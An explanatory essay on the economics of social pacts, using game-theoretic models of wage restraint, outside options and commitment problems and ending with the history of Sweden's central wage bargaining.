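# Why social pacts hold or collapse when technology shifts bargaining power

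## What a social pact is and what each side gives up

A social pact is an agreement among organised interests, usually trade unions, employers' associations and a government, that covers a large part of an economy. Governments in Western Europe have used them since the middle of the twentieth century, at first mainly to hold down inflation without raising unemployment, and later also to reform pensions, taxes and labour law. Each party gives up a gain it could take alone because it expects the others to do the same. Usually no court can force a union to ask for less than it could win, or a firm to build a factory, so a pact lasts only while the parties prefer it to what they could get without it. New technology can change that comparison, as can a recession, a new government or a shift in monetary policy.

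Scholars define social pacts differently. *After the euro and enlargement* (Pochet, Keune and Natali, 2010) defines a pact as any set of agreements, formal or informal, through which governments and organised interests negotiate and carry out policy changes in several connected fields. *Reinterpreting social pacts* defines it more strictly, as a publicly announced contract that names the issues and targets, the means of reaching them and each signatory's tasks. The stricter definition has a practical advantage because the parties can check each other's actions against a published list of tasks.

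In Luxembourg, for example, the government reached an agreement with the unions and the employers' body UEL on 4 June 2026 in response to rising energy costs. *Tripartite* (Grasser, 2026) described a deal that pleased employees, firms, civil servants and farmers because the state put a lot of public money into it. The state could afford this because tax receipts in the first five months of the year were 800 million euros higher than a year earlier. In October the government extended the measures to 2027 (Chronicle.lu, *Government Agrees to Extend Tripartite Measures to 2027*, 2026).

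An incomes policy is narrower than a social pact. It is an attempt to hold down inflation by limiting the growth of wages, and sometimes of prices, by agreement or by law. Finland had about four decades of incomes policy agreements, including one for 2005 to 2007. Corporatism is a standing system in which a few large organisations of workers and employers negotiate public policy with the government. Sweden until the mid-1980s is the usual model case, as Erik Olin Wright (2000) notes in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*. The organisations that negotiate are called peak organisations. They are national bodies that bargain for many unions or employers' associations, such as LO, Sweden's confederation of blue-collar unions.

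A country can have pacts without much corporatism. Hassel's *The Politics of Social Pacts* (2003) lists four successful pacts each for Ireland and Italy between 1987 and 1998, although neither country had the centralised institutions that theorists then thought pacts required. Sweden and Germany, which had a corporatist tradition, struggled to reach national agreements in the same period.

### The exchange and its temptations

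Wright adopts the political scientist Adam Przeworski's account of the core bargain. Workers act in ways that let firms earn profits, and owners commit to putting some of those profits into investment and some into pay rises. On this view, a worker who accepts a smaller rise today is in effect investing through the employer. The sacrifice makes sense only if the money goes into plant, jobs or later wages.

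The government has reason to join because it depends on taxes from a profitable economy and faces voters who dislike both inflation and unemployment. In return for restraint, it can offer tax cuts, social spending or a say in policy. Hassel adds that it can strengthen the organisations themselves, through state funding or a recognised monopoly on representing their members. The government does not have to take part in the negotiations. Pochet and colleagues describe governments that let it be known that they will reward unions and employers who reach an agreement.

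The sides do not make these concessions at the same time. Union members get a smaller pay rise from the first pay packet, while the new factory or better pension comes later, if at all. This gap in timing means that every side can cheat.

A union can take the largest raise it can win while other unions' restraint keeps prices steady. A firm that is short of staff can offer more than the agreed wage and draw workers away from competitors that keep to the pact. When many firms do this, local pay rises above the level in the central agreement, which economists call wage drift. Employers as a group may instead be tempted to hold wages at the agreed level and pay the extra profit to shareholders rather than invest it. A government can enjoy low inflation up to an election and drop the promised spending afterwards. It may also lose the election and be unable to deliver that spending, even though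 the unions have already restrained wages.

### Why each union would rather the others held back

Wage restraint is difficult even without considering employers and governments, because each union has to hold back its wage demands when other unions may not. Sandiant (1993), in *Corporatism and Foul Economic Weather*, a doctoral thesis on Sweden, explains the problem with a standard payoff table, applied here to two unions. The first number in each cell is union A's result, and the second is union B's.

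| | B restrains wages | B takes the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains wages** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **A takes the full rise** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B restrains, union A gets 1 by also restraining and 2 by refusing. If B takes the full rise, A loses 2 by holding back, since its members pay the higher prices out of smaller wages, but only 1 by taking the full rise too. A therefore does one point better by refusing restraint whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up at −1 when they could have had 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not remove it, because a union that believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own, though restraint can become worthwhile if the two expect to deal with each other year after year.

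Real economies have dozens of unions, which makes the problem worse. One union's settlement barely moves the national price level, so its own restraint gains its members almost nothing. If the employer can raise prices to cover a large settlement, workers elsewhere, pensioners and the unemployed bear the cost. According to Hassel, a small bargaining unit also cannot know what the others will settle for, so it adds a margin for expected inflation on top of the real wage it wants. When all the units do this, they produce the inflation they were guarding against.

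The economist Mancur Olson argued that the size of the organisation changes this calculation. In *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, Olson starts with a group whose members earn 1 per cent of the national income. If the group forces up its own wages or wins a protective tariff, its members keep the whole gain but bear only 1 per cent of the damage to the economy. In general, a group with a share *s* of national income that can win an amount *R* for itself, at a cost *L* to the whole society, profits from doing so as long as

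*R* > *sL*, or equivalently *L*/*R* < 1/*s*.

A group whose members earn 1 per cent of national income gains even if the economy loses up to 100 times what the group wins. If its members earn half the national income, it should stop once the damage reaches twice the gain. Olson called groups with such a large share encompassing, and gave the union confederation LO and the Swedish Employers' Federation as examples. According to Econlib, practically all unionised manual workers in Sweden belonged to LO. A confederation that broad has few outsiders to whom it can pass on a price rise. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, written for general readers in Resources, Olson compares narrow groups to wrestlers in a china shop who break more than they carry off.

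The formula gives the leaders of a large confederation a reason to want restraint, but it gives a local branch no reason to obey them, since the branch is small and bears little of the damage. Olson saw this problem and warned that encompassing organisations tend to break down over time or fall under the influence of small factions of their members. Membership is also an imperfect guide to how much of the harm a union will bear. Sandiant points out that a small union will feel much of the harm it sets off if its breach is conspicuous and others promptly copy it.

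Gustafsson (1986), in *Rise and Decline of Nations*, objected to Olson's argument on the grounds that Sweden grew strongly between 1870 and 1970 even though it had many well-organised interest groups throughout, and found little support for the special role Olson gave to broad organisations. This weakens Olson's account of why countries prosper, but his narrower point, that a group cares more about damage when it bears more of it, does not depend on Swedish growth rates.

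### Sharing gains and sharing losses

Sandiant separates pacts made in "fair weather", when the parties divide the proceeds of growth, from pacts made in "foul weather", when they divide losses. Sandiant argues that in practice members go along passively with a central plan that brings them something each year, but have to be persuaded or compelled once it brings a loss. Well-paid groups with strong bargaining positions then have a reason to shift the loss onto weaker ones. In strict game theory the difference between gains and losses should not matter, because a union that loses 1 under the pact and would lose 3 without it should stay, just as it would for a gain.

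A small model in the thesis shows how an outside shock can cause an unchanged bargain to reduce investment. An economy produces 100 units and invests 20 of them, and each unit invested adds 0.1 to the next period's output, so output grows by 2. If workers and owners together raise their incomes by 1.6, investment increases by 0.4 and growth speeds up. If a shock, such as a jump in oil prices or the loss of an export market, then takes away 0.5 per cent of output each period, growth falls to 1.5 and the same income increase of 1.6 reduces investment. Workers and owners can get investment growing again by limiting their combined increase to 1, but they have to reopen a bargain that both thought was settled.

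European pacts of the 1960s and 1970s generally distributed growing resources. Pochet and colleagues describe later pacts as products of "permanent austerity" and the search for competitiveness. Scholars gave this new type names such as "competitive corporatism" and "lean" corporatism (Siegel 2005, *Social pacts revisited*).

Hassel traces the change to monetary policy. In the 1970s a government that wanted both high employment and low inflation needed the unions' help, and gave them something in return. Then the German central bank raised interest rates sharply to fight the inflation that followed the 1973 oil shock, and other countries gradually copied its policy or tied their currencies to the German mark. After that, excessive wage settlements led to unemployment, and governments could offer the unions a choice between negotiated wage restraint and a harsher adjustment without negotiation.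 The unions might still gain from signing, but only compared with that harsher adjustment. Luxembourg's agreement of 2026 shows that a government with money to spend can still conclude a pact of the older, more generous kind.

### A truce or a larger total

Pacts can be sorted by losses and gains or, as Wright does, by what sustains them. In a *negative* compromise, workers and employers are strong enough to hurt each other but too weak to win, so they exchange concessions and stop fighting. The concessions are real, but they only reflect the balance of force. In a *positive* compromise, each side does something useful for the other, which increases what there is to share.

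Wright ties the difference to the collective power of workers. When workers are barely organised, employers can punish resistance with little harm to themselves, and workers do better to submit. Moderately strong unions can do considerable damage but win little that lasts, and this is the situation in which a truce arises. When unions are stronger still, both sides lose badly from open conflict and could gain from cooperation, so their payoffs have the same ordering as those of the two unions in the table above.

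Employers can gain from a strong union partly because wage restraint requires somebody to stop firms from poaching workers and unions from demanding too much, and a strong confederation can discipline both. Wright also points to Germany's works councils, which are elected to represent employees inside a firm. Workers who have secure jobs and a say in decisions share more information, help design better training and have less reason to resist new machinery.

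Employers do worse at first as unions gain power, then recover some of the loss once unions are strong enough to be useful to them. Wright calls this curve a reverse J. The recovery is only partial because employers would do best with unorganised workers who cooperated anyway. Wright assumes this last point and concedes that direct evidence for it is hard to find. If the assumption is right, even a pact that benefits everyone depends partly on the unions' ability to make trouble, and employers may abandon the pact when that ability fades.

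### What each party could get elsewhere

An outside option is what a party can expect to get if it leaves the pact or the pact ends. In Sandiant's examples, which follow the social theorist Jon Elster, a worker's outside option depends on the chance of another job and the level of public benefits. An employer's depends on whether it can find replacement staff, move elsewhere or sell the business, and a government's depends on whether it can manage the economy without the unions' cooperation. Elster distinguishes outside options from the means of sitting out a dispute, such as a strike fund or a stockpile of goods. These resources affect how the parties divide the gains from a deal, while outside options set the least that each will accept.

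Suppose a pact would give unions and employers a total of 100 to divide, and each could secure 40 without it. The pact then produces a joint gain of 20, and an even split gives each side 50. If employers become able to secure 55 on their own, an even split would give them less than they could get without a pact, and the joint gain falls to 5. If they can secure 65, no division satisfies both sides, because together they would need at least 105.

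Technology can move these figures in three ways:

- It can make some workers scarcer. People who can run or repair new equipment find several firms bidding for them, and a uniform central wage then holds them back. They and the firms that want them can both gain from a separate deal.
- It can make other workers replaceable. They lose bargaining power twice over, since their prospects elsewhere are worse and a strike by them costs the employer less.
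- It can let firms relocate or do without the pact, for instance by making it cheaper to produce abroad and ship the goods home. Employers then gain an alternative even if the work itself has not changed.

Technology can strengthen a pact as well as weaken it. Wright observes that rapid technical change makes it more costly for employers to negotiate over each new method, but also raises the value of a workforce that will accept the method without resistance. Unions can also weaken for reasons other than technology. Pochet and colleagues judged that by 2010 European unions stood to lose more from a failure to agree than governments or employers did. They attributed the unions' weakness to falling membership, rising unemployment and stronger international competition. Of these, only international competition has an obvious connection with cheaper transport and communication.

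## When a promise no court enforces is worth keeping

Every party to a pact can gain for a while by cheating, so a pact that no court enforces has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The theory of repeated games, in which the same parties repeatedly face the same choices, gives a simple condition for this.

### The condition for keeping a pact

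Suppose a party receives a payoff *c* in each period it keeps the pact. If it cheats, it receives a larger payoff *d* for one period. The others then notice, the pact ends, and the party receives its outside option *o* in every later period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the party values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.8 and periods of a year, a payoff of 10 is worth 8 today if it arrives in one year and 6.4 if it arrives in two.

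A party that always keeps the pact expects *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1−δ). A party that cheats expects *d* + δ*o*/(1−δ). Multiplying both totals by (1−δ) turns them into averages per period, and the party stays if

*c* ≥ (1−δ)*d* + δ*o*.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the cheating payoff and the outside option. The more patient a party is, the more weight it puts on the outside option.

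In this example, a party earns *c* = 10 per period under the pact and *d* = 14 in the period when it cheats, with a discount factor of δ = 0.8. If its outside option *o* is 6, cheating is worth 2.8 + 4.8 = 7.6 per period, well below the 10 that the pact pays. Each extra unit of outside option adds 0.8 to the value of cheating, so cheating and keeping the pact are worth the same at *o* = 9. The table also gives the lowest discount factor at which the party would stay, (*d*−*c*)/(*d*−*o*).

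| Outside option | Value of cheating per period, at δ = 0.8 | Lowest δ at which the party stays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.6 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 0.80 |
| 9.5 | 10.4 | 0.89 |

If the outside option is between 9 and 10, the party leaves the pact even though it will get less in every later period, because the 4 extra units it takes in the first period outweigh those small losses. A pact can therefore fail well before outside options grow so large that no division of the proceeds could satisfy everyone.

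At *o* = 9.5 the party is short by 0.4. A transfer of 0.4 per period from the other side restores the pact, provided the party receives it only after keeping its word. If the money arrives at the start of each period, a party that cheats also gets that period's payment, so the transfer has to be 0.5. The other side must also be able to afford the transfer, because the same condition applies to it. An employers' association with the same payoffs and an outside option of 6 needs 7.6 to stay, so it can give up to 2.4. If its outside option is 8.8, it needs 9.84 and can spare only 0.16. The pact then fails, even though it produces 20 per period and the two outside options total only 18.3.

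For the two unions in the earlier payoff table, where *c* = 1, *d* = 2 and *o* = −1, the condition is δ ≥ 1/3. They can sustain restraint even if they value a payoff next year only a third as much as the same payoff this year.

The discount factor reflects the chance that the pact will survive as well as the party's patience. A pact may end for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, such as a change of government, and this risk lowers the value of future rewards. If the pact has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The party then stays only if its outside option is no higher than about 8.4, down from 9. A government that expects to lose the next election has less to gain from keeping its promises, and the unions have less reason to rely on them.

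### Wage drift and the problem of detection

So far, the other parties have always noticed cheating after one period. If they may miss it in any given period, the pact is harder to sustain, and better outside options make it harder still. In the example with δ = 0.8, a party with an outside option of 6 keeps the pact if the chance of detection each period is at least one in four. With an outside option of 8, the chance must be at least one in two, and with 9, detection must be certain.

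Central bargainers permit some wage drift, often for good reasons, although it makes breaches of the agreement harder to detect. In *Getting Together and Breaking Apart*, Freeman and Gibbons (1995) accept that central bargaining can restrain inflation, but argue that a central agreement responds badly to local conditions. A plant that cannot fill its vacancies may need to pay more than the national rate, while the same increase at a plant with a queue of applicants only adds to inflation.

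*The Rise and Fall of Centralized Wage Bargaining* (Ortigueira 2011) models local firms and unions that know of a change in their productivity or prices that the central federation cannot observe. If the central agreement provides for 3 per cent and a plant settles for 5, the centre cannot tell whether the plant was really short of workers or the two local parties simply preferred a higher wage, and neither has much reason to tell it. The centre can forbid all wage drift, which makes breaches easy to see but leaves some plants short of staff, or it can permit more drift and no longer be able to tell who is cheating.

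A small example, simpler than Freeman and Gibbons's model, shows how the centre might choose. Suppose half of all workplaces need to pay 2 percentage points above the central rate, and the other half need nothing extra but take whatever the centre permits. The centre sets a single allowance *a* for everyone. Let the harm from unjustified drift be *a*², and the harm from unmet need be *k*(2−*a*)², where *k* measures how costly inflexibility is. The total harm is smallest at

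*a* = 2*k*/(1+*k*).

The best allowance is half a point if *k* is 1/3, 1 point if *k* is 1, and 1.5 points if *k* is 3. Freeman and Gibbons also find that the centre's best policy moves towards decentralisation as inflexibility becomes more costly. A central agreement can therefore loosen without a revolt, because the centre itself has good reason to make concessions. The looser rules then make it easier for local parties to hide cheating.

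Freeman and Gibbons were thinking mainly of Sweden, where the engineering industry left the central wage bargain in 1983. They list several causes for the decline of central bargaining, including wider pay differences between skilled and unskilled workers and shorter product life cycles, both of which new technology can bring about. They also list the growth of white-collar and public-sector unions, which is not directly connected with technology. The model doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because anything that makes uniform wages more costly has the same effect in it.

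### Technology that raises skilled workers' outside option

Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante (2001), in *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality*, model what happens to a union when new technology improves the prospects of only some of its members. They treat the union as a coalition of skilled and unskilled workers held together by wage compression, a narrowing of the pay differences between them. Skilled workers accept lower pay than they could otherwise earn, as long as they would lose more by leaving.

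The model has a traditional industry, such as textiles, and a modern one, such as software. A skilled worker produces *h* in the traditional industry and *Ah* in the modern one, where *A* is greater than 1. An unskilled worker produces a smaller amount, *l*, in the traditional industry and nothing in the modern one. Any worker who changes employer pays a cost *e* to learn the new firm's methods. Workers without advanced education join a traditional firm before they discover whether they are skilled, and most turn out to be unskilled. The unskilled majority then votes on the union's wage policy.

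This majority wants to pay skilled workers as little as possible without driving them away. A skilled worker who leaves for the modern industry earns *Ah* − *e*, where *e* is the cost of moving, so the union must pay at least that. Anything skilled workers produce beyond that amount raises unskilled pay. The arrangement works as long as the extra output from moving, (*A*−1)*h*, is smaller than *e*.

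Suppose *h* is 10, *l* is 6, *e* is 3, and one worker in three is skilled. The next table shows what happens as technology improves only in the modern industry.

| Modern industry's advantage, *A* | Skilled pay in the traditional industry | Unskilled pay in the traditional industry | Pay in the modern industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 10 | 6 | 13 |

Workers in the traditional industry are as productive as before, but the unskilled ones lose 1 unit of pay because their skilled colleagues have better alternatives. At *A* = 1.3 everyone earns what they produce, and the union has nothing left to redistribute. Skilled workers leave beyond that point, but membership starts shrinking earlier and less visibly, because more young people pay for an education and go straight into the modern industry. In American survey data for 1976 to 1992, Acemoglu and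 colleagues found that until the late 1980s union membership fell much faster among young workers than among older ones.

The split wastes no output if the union only moved income from skilled to unskilled workers. Skilled workers leave exactly when the extra output from moving exceeds the cost of moving, which is also when a planner trying to maximize total output would move them. The split still leaves unskilled workers worse off.

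The result changes if wage compression also makes training possible. Workers will not pay a firm for training if they cannot prove whether it took place, because the firm could take the money and do nothing. A firm will pay for training only if it raises a worker's output by more than the worker's wage. In the numerical example, training costs 1 per worker and succeeds half the time. Success adds 4 to output, so the average gain of 2 exceeds the cost. If skilled pay also exceeds unskilled pay by 4, the firm gains nothing from training. It covers its cost only if the pay gap is 2 or less. In this version, the union's task is to stop firms from poaching each other's trained workers and from dismissing unskilled workers whose pay exceeds their output.

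With these figures, the pay gap needed to keep skilled workers exceeds 2 once *A* passes about 1.17. Training then stops and the union collapses, although moving skilled workers to the modern industry is not worthwhile until *A* reaches 1.3. Between those two values, output per worker in the traditional industry, after training costs, drops from 8 to about 7.3. The union collapses too soon because skilled workers ignore the benefit their membership gives unskilled workers.

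Acemoglu and colleagues also consider risk-averse workers who take a job before they know whether they will turn out to be skilled, and so value compressed wages as insurance. As technology improves, the union can offer only partial insurance, and when skilled workers leave, it can offer none.

The timing gives the theory some support. In the United States, wage inequality began to surge in the early 1970s, but the overall unionisation rate did not fall until the 1980s. In Britain, inequality turned sharply upwards in 1977, while union membership rates kept rising until 1979. This is the order one would expect if better outside pay drew members away. But law and politics changed too. Margaret Thatcher's government restricted unions in Britain, and Ronald Reagan confronted striking air traffic controllers in the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that unions were probably declining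 before these events, but they do not argue that technology was the only cause.

A national wage agreement also compresses wages, and Ortigueira traces its decline to a similar widening of productivity differences, but through a different mechanism. In Ortigueira's model, unions bargain together because of unemployment benefits. When one union pushes wages up and some of its members lose their jobs, taxpayers across the economy pay for most of their benefits. Swedish unions contributed only about 6 per cent of the cost. Each union's best wage demand then depends on what it expects the others to do, and unions that bargain separately can end up with an outcome that all of them would rather avoid. Central bargaining prevents this. Cheaper machinery that mainly helps skilled workers widens the productivity gap, which in the model eliminates the bad outcome and therefore the reason to bargain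 together. Simulations with realistic numbers produced both the rise and the fall of central bargaining, which shows that the mechanism could have worked this way, though Ortigueira presents it as one hypothesis among several.

### When two parties leave together

Scarce workers and the firms that want them may defect jointly, leaving a national agreement to sign their own. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) shows that future rewards and punishments can often prevent joint defection, even though it seems harder to deter than cheating by one party because the partners can share the proceeds. A joint deal needs the consent of everyone in it, so the other parties to the national agreement need to make only one partner unwilling.

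Their opening example has three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and a room for two. Each month Ann and Bella share, which is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Bella, while Carol is left out and gets 1. Bella would get 3 from sharing with Carol, and Carol would get 2, so both want to switch. Suppose everyone expects that after such a switch Ann and Carol will share from the next month onwards. Bella then gets 3 once and 1 for ever after, and prefers to stay with Ann if

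(1−δ)3 + δ1 ≤ 2,

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. This is the condition for keeping a pact again, with *c* = 2, *d* = 3 and *o* = 1. Carol is never punished and even does better afterwards, but cannot switch without Bella.

Ali and Liu call the person in Bella's position a scapegoat. They prove that if the parties are patient enough, and no two of them have interests that always move together, choosing the right scapegoats makes groups no harder to deter than individuals. A group whose interests coincide completely behaves like a single party, so nobody can split it.

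Whether the parties can act jointly also affects which punishments are credible. The simplest threat between two unions is that one breach will start a wage race that never ends. But once the race has begun, both unions would gain by agreeing to return to restraint, and if they can make that agreement they will, so the threat loses its force. Ali and Liu find that in a prisoner's dilemma, any punishment that treats both sides alike has this defect. A punishment that falls on the cheat and leaves the injured party no worse off can still work, because the injured party has no reason to call it off. For a social pact, the *o* in the condition must therefore be an outcome that the other parties would be willing to impose.

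A firm that gains a lot can compensate a union that expects to suffer later. Whether such payments undo all this depends on whether others can see them. Ali and Liu consider a buyer who needs 10 units a period, each worth 1 dollar, and two suppliers who can produce them at no cost. In a single period, the buyer can play the suppliers off against each other and keep all 10 dollars. If the relationship repeats with δ = 2/3, the three can sustain a split of 4 dollars for the buyer and 3 for each supplier.

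The buyer might try to cut out one supplier and split the 10 dollars with the other. If everyone can see the split, the following rule prevents this. When the buyer takes 4 or more, all three return permanently to the outcome in which the buyer keeps everything. The supplier who joined the deal then gets at most 6 once and nothing later, which averages 2 per period, less than 3. When the buyer takes less than 4, the others ignore the deal, and the buyer has lost money.

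Secret payments defeat the rule. The buyer can hand the whole 10 dollars to the supplier this period and keep all 10 in every later period. The supplier then averages 3.33 dollars instead of 3, and the buyer 6.67 instead of 4. No other rule does better, because the outsiders cannot tell which partner to punish. Ali and Liu prove that when payments are secret, the only stable division gives the buyer everything.

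They apply the result to wages. If only the employer and the employee know what a job pays, firms and workers cannot sustain any outcome beyond what competition would produce in a single period. Public wages make many more outcomes sustainable. Transparency helps workers hold out together for higher pay when they are plentiful, but helps firms hold pay down together when workers are scarce. For a central wage agreement, this implies that publishing local settlements makes joint defection easier to deter, while confidential bonuses and individual contracts make it harder to deter. The drift in Freeman and Gibbons's model therefore creates a second problem, since a centre that cannot judge local deals also has trouble targeting punishment.

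### A shift that has happened and a shift still to come

All of this assumes that the parties face the same situation in every period. But a new technology may change their outside options over time, and then it matters a great deal whether the change has already happened.

Suppose everybody knows that the outside option of our earlier union, with *c* = 10, *d* = 14 and δ = 0.8, will be worth 9.5 from next year onwards. The parties can renegotiate next year, when a transfer of 0.4 a year will keep the union in. But the prospect of that transfer is not quite enough to stop the union cheating this year. If it cheats now, it gets 14 and then 9.5 a year, which averages 10.4. If it stays, it gets 10 now and 10.4 a year later, which averages 10.32. The employers can prevent this by starting the payments of 0.4 immediately, or by promising 0.5 a year from next year. But the union can foresee that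 the employers will have a reason to pay only 0.4 next year, because that will be enough to keep it in. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

A larger expected shift can do more damage. If both sides know that the pact will end next year whatever they do, cheating this year loses them nothing later, so each compares only the 14 from cheating with the 10 from cooperating. The pact then collapses a year before the technology arrives. If the known end is five years away, both sides expect cheating in the fourth year, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the third, and so on back to the present.

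Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, worked out how large an expected shift must be to make failure certain. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use force, a strike or some other costly means to secure a share. Let *B* be the value of all present and future benefits. Let *M* and *N* be the payoffs that the two parties can guarantee themselves from now on, whatever the other does. The bargaining surplus, which is what they can gain together by agreeing, is *B* − (*M* + *N*). If the first party expects to be able to guarantee itself *M*′ from next period, an efficient outcome is impossible when

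δ*M*′ − *M* > *B* − (*M* + *N*).

No efficient equilibrium exists if every efficient path the parties could follow has a point where the expected shift in one party's guaranteed payoff is larger than the bargaining surplus. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no party gains by changing its own plan alone. It is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off.

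Suppose *B* is 100 and the parties can now guarantee themselves 40 and 45, which leaves a surplus of 15. The first party expects its guarantee to rise next period to an amount worth 60 today, a shift of 20, which is more than the surplus. If the second party waits, the first will later insist on at least 60, leaving at most 40 for the second. The second party can get 45 by acting now, so it acts, although the two could have shared the surplus of 15 by agreeing.

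Powell's clearest example concerns two states that dispute a territory yielding benefits of 1 per period. One state is growing stronger and the other is declining. The symbols here have new meanings:

- *p* is the rising state's chance of winning a war fought now.
- Δ is the amount by which that chance grows each period.
- *d* is the declining state's cost of fighting, and *r* is the rising state's cost, both as amounts per period.
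- δ is still the discount factor.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 1 − *p* − *d* per period. If it waits, the best it could possibly get is the whole benefit this period, and afterwards everything that the rising state could not win by fighting next period, or 1 − (*p* + Δ − *r*). Fighting beats even this best case if

δΔ > (1−δ)*p* + *d* + δ*r*.

With δ = 0.95, *p* = 0.3 and both costs equal to 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.1125. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by 0.12 a period, the left-hand side is 0.114, and bargaining must fail because fighting gives the declining state 0.65 per period, while the best peace gives it 0.6485. If the chance grows by 0.10, the left-hand side is only 0.095, and the condition does not hold.

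The condition is sufficient for failure but not necessary. It compares war with the best peace the declining state could hope for, and the peace actually on offer may be worse. The parties may also fail to agree for other reasons, such as misjudging each other's strength. A shift of 0.10 therefore means only that this argument no longer proves peace impossible, not that peace is guaranteed.

A large upfront payment could solve the problem if the party that gains from the shift had the money. Powell illustrates the difficulty with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups. In an economic crisis the rich lose little by overthrowing a government of the poor, and the poor would like to buy them off with low taxes. Taxes cannot go below zero, so one year of low taxes is not enough and the poor have to promise several. But the crisis will probably end before those years are up, and once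 the threat of a coup has gone, the poor will want to raise taxes again. The rich expect this and seize power while they can. A union whose members are about to become replaceable is in a similar position if the employer offers it compensation over twenty years but could stop paying after two.

Powell's condition never holds in an unchanging repeated game. Each party can guarantee itself the same payoff next period as now, so the expected shift is never positive after discounting, while the surplus is never negative. Sufficiently patient parties can therefore always find an efficient arrangement. The test of *c* against *d* and *o* is the right one once a shift is over and the parties can bargain again on the new terms. If the shift is still to come, Powell's comparison is needed as well.

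Sometimes the agreement itself shifts bargaining power. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lists bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power as one of the situations in which large, rapid shifts can lead to conflict. In *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, Busch and Muthoo (2025) analyse a peaceful version in which two parties settle one issue and then bargain over another. Their main example is land reform in poor villages, where landlords who give up land also lose power over wages and credit.

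The same model applies to a union whose employer asks it to accept new working methods. Suppose the methods and the wage agreement will each yield 10 a year to divide. At present the union gets 16 in total and the employer gets 2. Once the methods are in place, the two will have equal power over wages and will each get 5 from the wage agreement. Even if the union received the whole 10 from the new methods, it would end up with 15, so it refuses, although the total would rise from 18 to 20. The employer could make the change worthwhile for the union by giving up more than 1 a year of its wage share, but nothing binds it to do so after the union has lost its advantage. Busch and Muthoo show that the parties would reach agreement, whatever their initial strengths, if settling the first issue did not change their bargaining power over the second. They also find that larger gains from the change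 make agreement more likely, because there is more to compensate the loser with.

It is uncertain how often real shifts are large enough to meet Powell's condition. In earlier work, Powell suggested that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to explain wars this way, though he conceded that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to find. The best direct evidence comes from legislatures, where a single election can transfer most of the power. American fiscal conservatives, for example, were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets an executive strike individual items from a budget, when they were politically weak and unlikely to keep control of the state legislature. They used a brief period of power to constrain their successors.

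Most new technology spreads more slowly than in the example. If it lowered a union's chance of winning an all-out dispute by 40 percentage points over twenty years, the average shift would be 2 points a year, not 12. But leaving a wage agreement usually costs less than fighting a war, and when costs are lower, a smaller shift can make bargaining fail. With both costs at 0.01 instead of 0.05, 4 points a year is enough. A shift of 2 points a year would still leave room to renegotiate. Bargaining is more likely to fail when the change comes all at once, for example when an employer opens an automated plant that can replace most of the old workforce within a year.

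## Sweden: the engineering industry leaves the central wage bargain it had built

Sweden's central wage bargain lasted more than a quarter of a century before the engineering industry left it in 1983. From 1956, LO and SAF, the employers' confederation, negotiated a national pay framework for blue-collar workers. The engineering employers' association, VF, had pressed SAF to bargain centrally, and the metalworkers' union, Metall, had called for a common wage policy as early as the 1920s. In 1983, VF and Metall left together to sign their own agreement. New machines had by then made some metalworkers scarce, but much else had also changed, and historians disagree about how much the machines mattered.

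### From Saltsjöbaden to central bargaining

In 1938 LO and SAF signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement, which set procedures for settling disputes. Both also accepted that high membership on each side was desirable (Kjellberg 2019, *Sweden*). Even so, the engineering industry had the biggest dispute in its history in 1945, according to Lundqvist (2005), in *The Employers in the Swedish Model*, a study of VF's archives. The calmest years were 1956 to 1965, when central bargaining was new.

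The Saltsjöbaden Agreement did not set wages. *The Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model* (Bengtsson) reports that in 1938 half of LO's 32 unions had no national agreement, and only 37 per cent of LO's members worked under one. It describes a policy of each union taking what it could get. LO gained the power to change this in 1941, when its congress allowed the board to examine member unions' agreements and to refuse strike support to a union that would not accept the board's terms.

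The first central agreement followed in 1952. Edin and Topel (1997) report in *Wage Policy and Restructuring* that SAF was its main advocate and that the unions joined reluctantly. Employers wanted to stop unions from "leapfrogging", or using each settlement as the starting point for a higher one. They also wanted to restrain each other, because labour was so scarce after the war that firms outbid their neighbours for it. In the 1950s the brewers' association even recommended larger rises than the union had demanded. Lundqvist describes central bargaining as a cartel through which employers hoped to fix the price of labour. Separate bargaining returned in 1953 and 1954, but central agreements became the norm from 1956.

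In 1968 economists from LO, SAF and the white-collar confederation TCO described the rule they thought wages had followed. Exporters have to accept world prices, so their wages can rise by the growth in their productivity plus the rise in world prices. Industries sheltered from foreign competition give similar increases and raise their own prices if their productivity grows more slowly. If productivity in exporting industries rises by 5 per cent and world prices rise by 2 per cent, wages can rise by 7 per cent, and a sheltered firm whose productivity rises by 3 per cent has to raise its prices by about 4 per cent.

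### Equal pay as a way to move workers

In a report to LO's 1951 congress, the LO economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner proposed that central bargaining also serve a "solidaristic" wage policy, under which workers would get equal pay for equal work whether or not their employer was profitable. The Rehn-Meidner model combined this policy with tight government budgets and public spending on retraining and on help for workers who moved to find jobs.

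Suppose an hour of work produces goods worth 12 in one firm and 8 in another, and local bargaining has set wages at 10 and 7. Both firms make money and stay open. If the wage becomes 9 in both, the weaker firm loses 1 on every hour worked, so it has to modernise or close. The stronger firm now keeps 3 an hour instead of 2 and can expand, and every worker who moves there produces 4 more an hour. The government has to keep its budget tight because weak firms could otherwise raise their prices and carry on.

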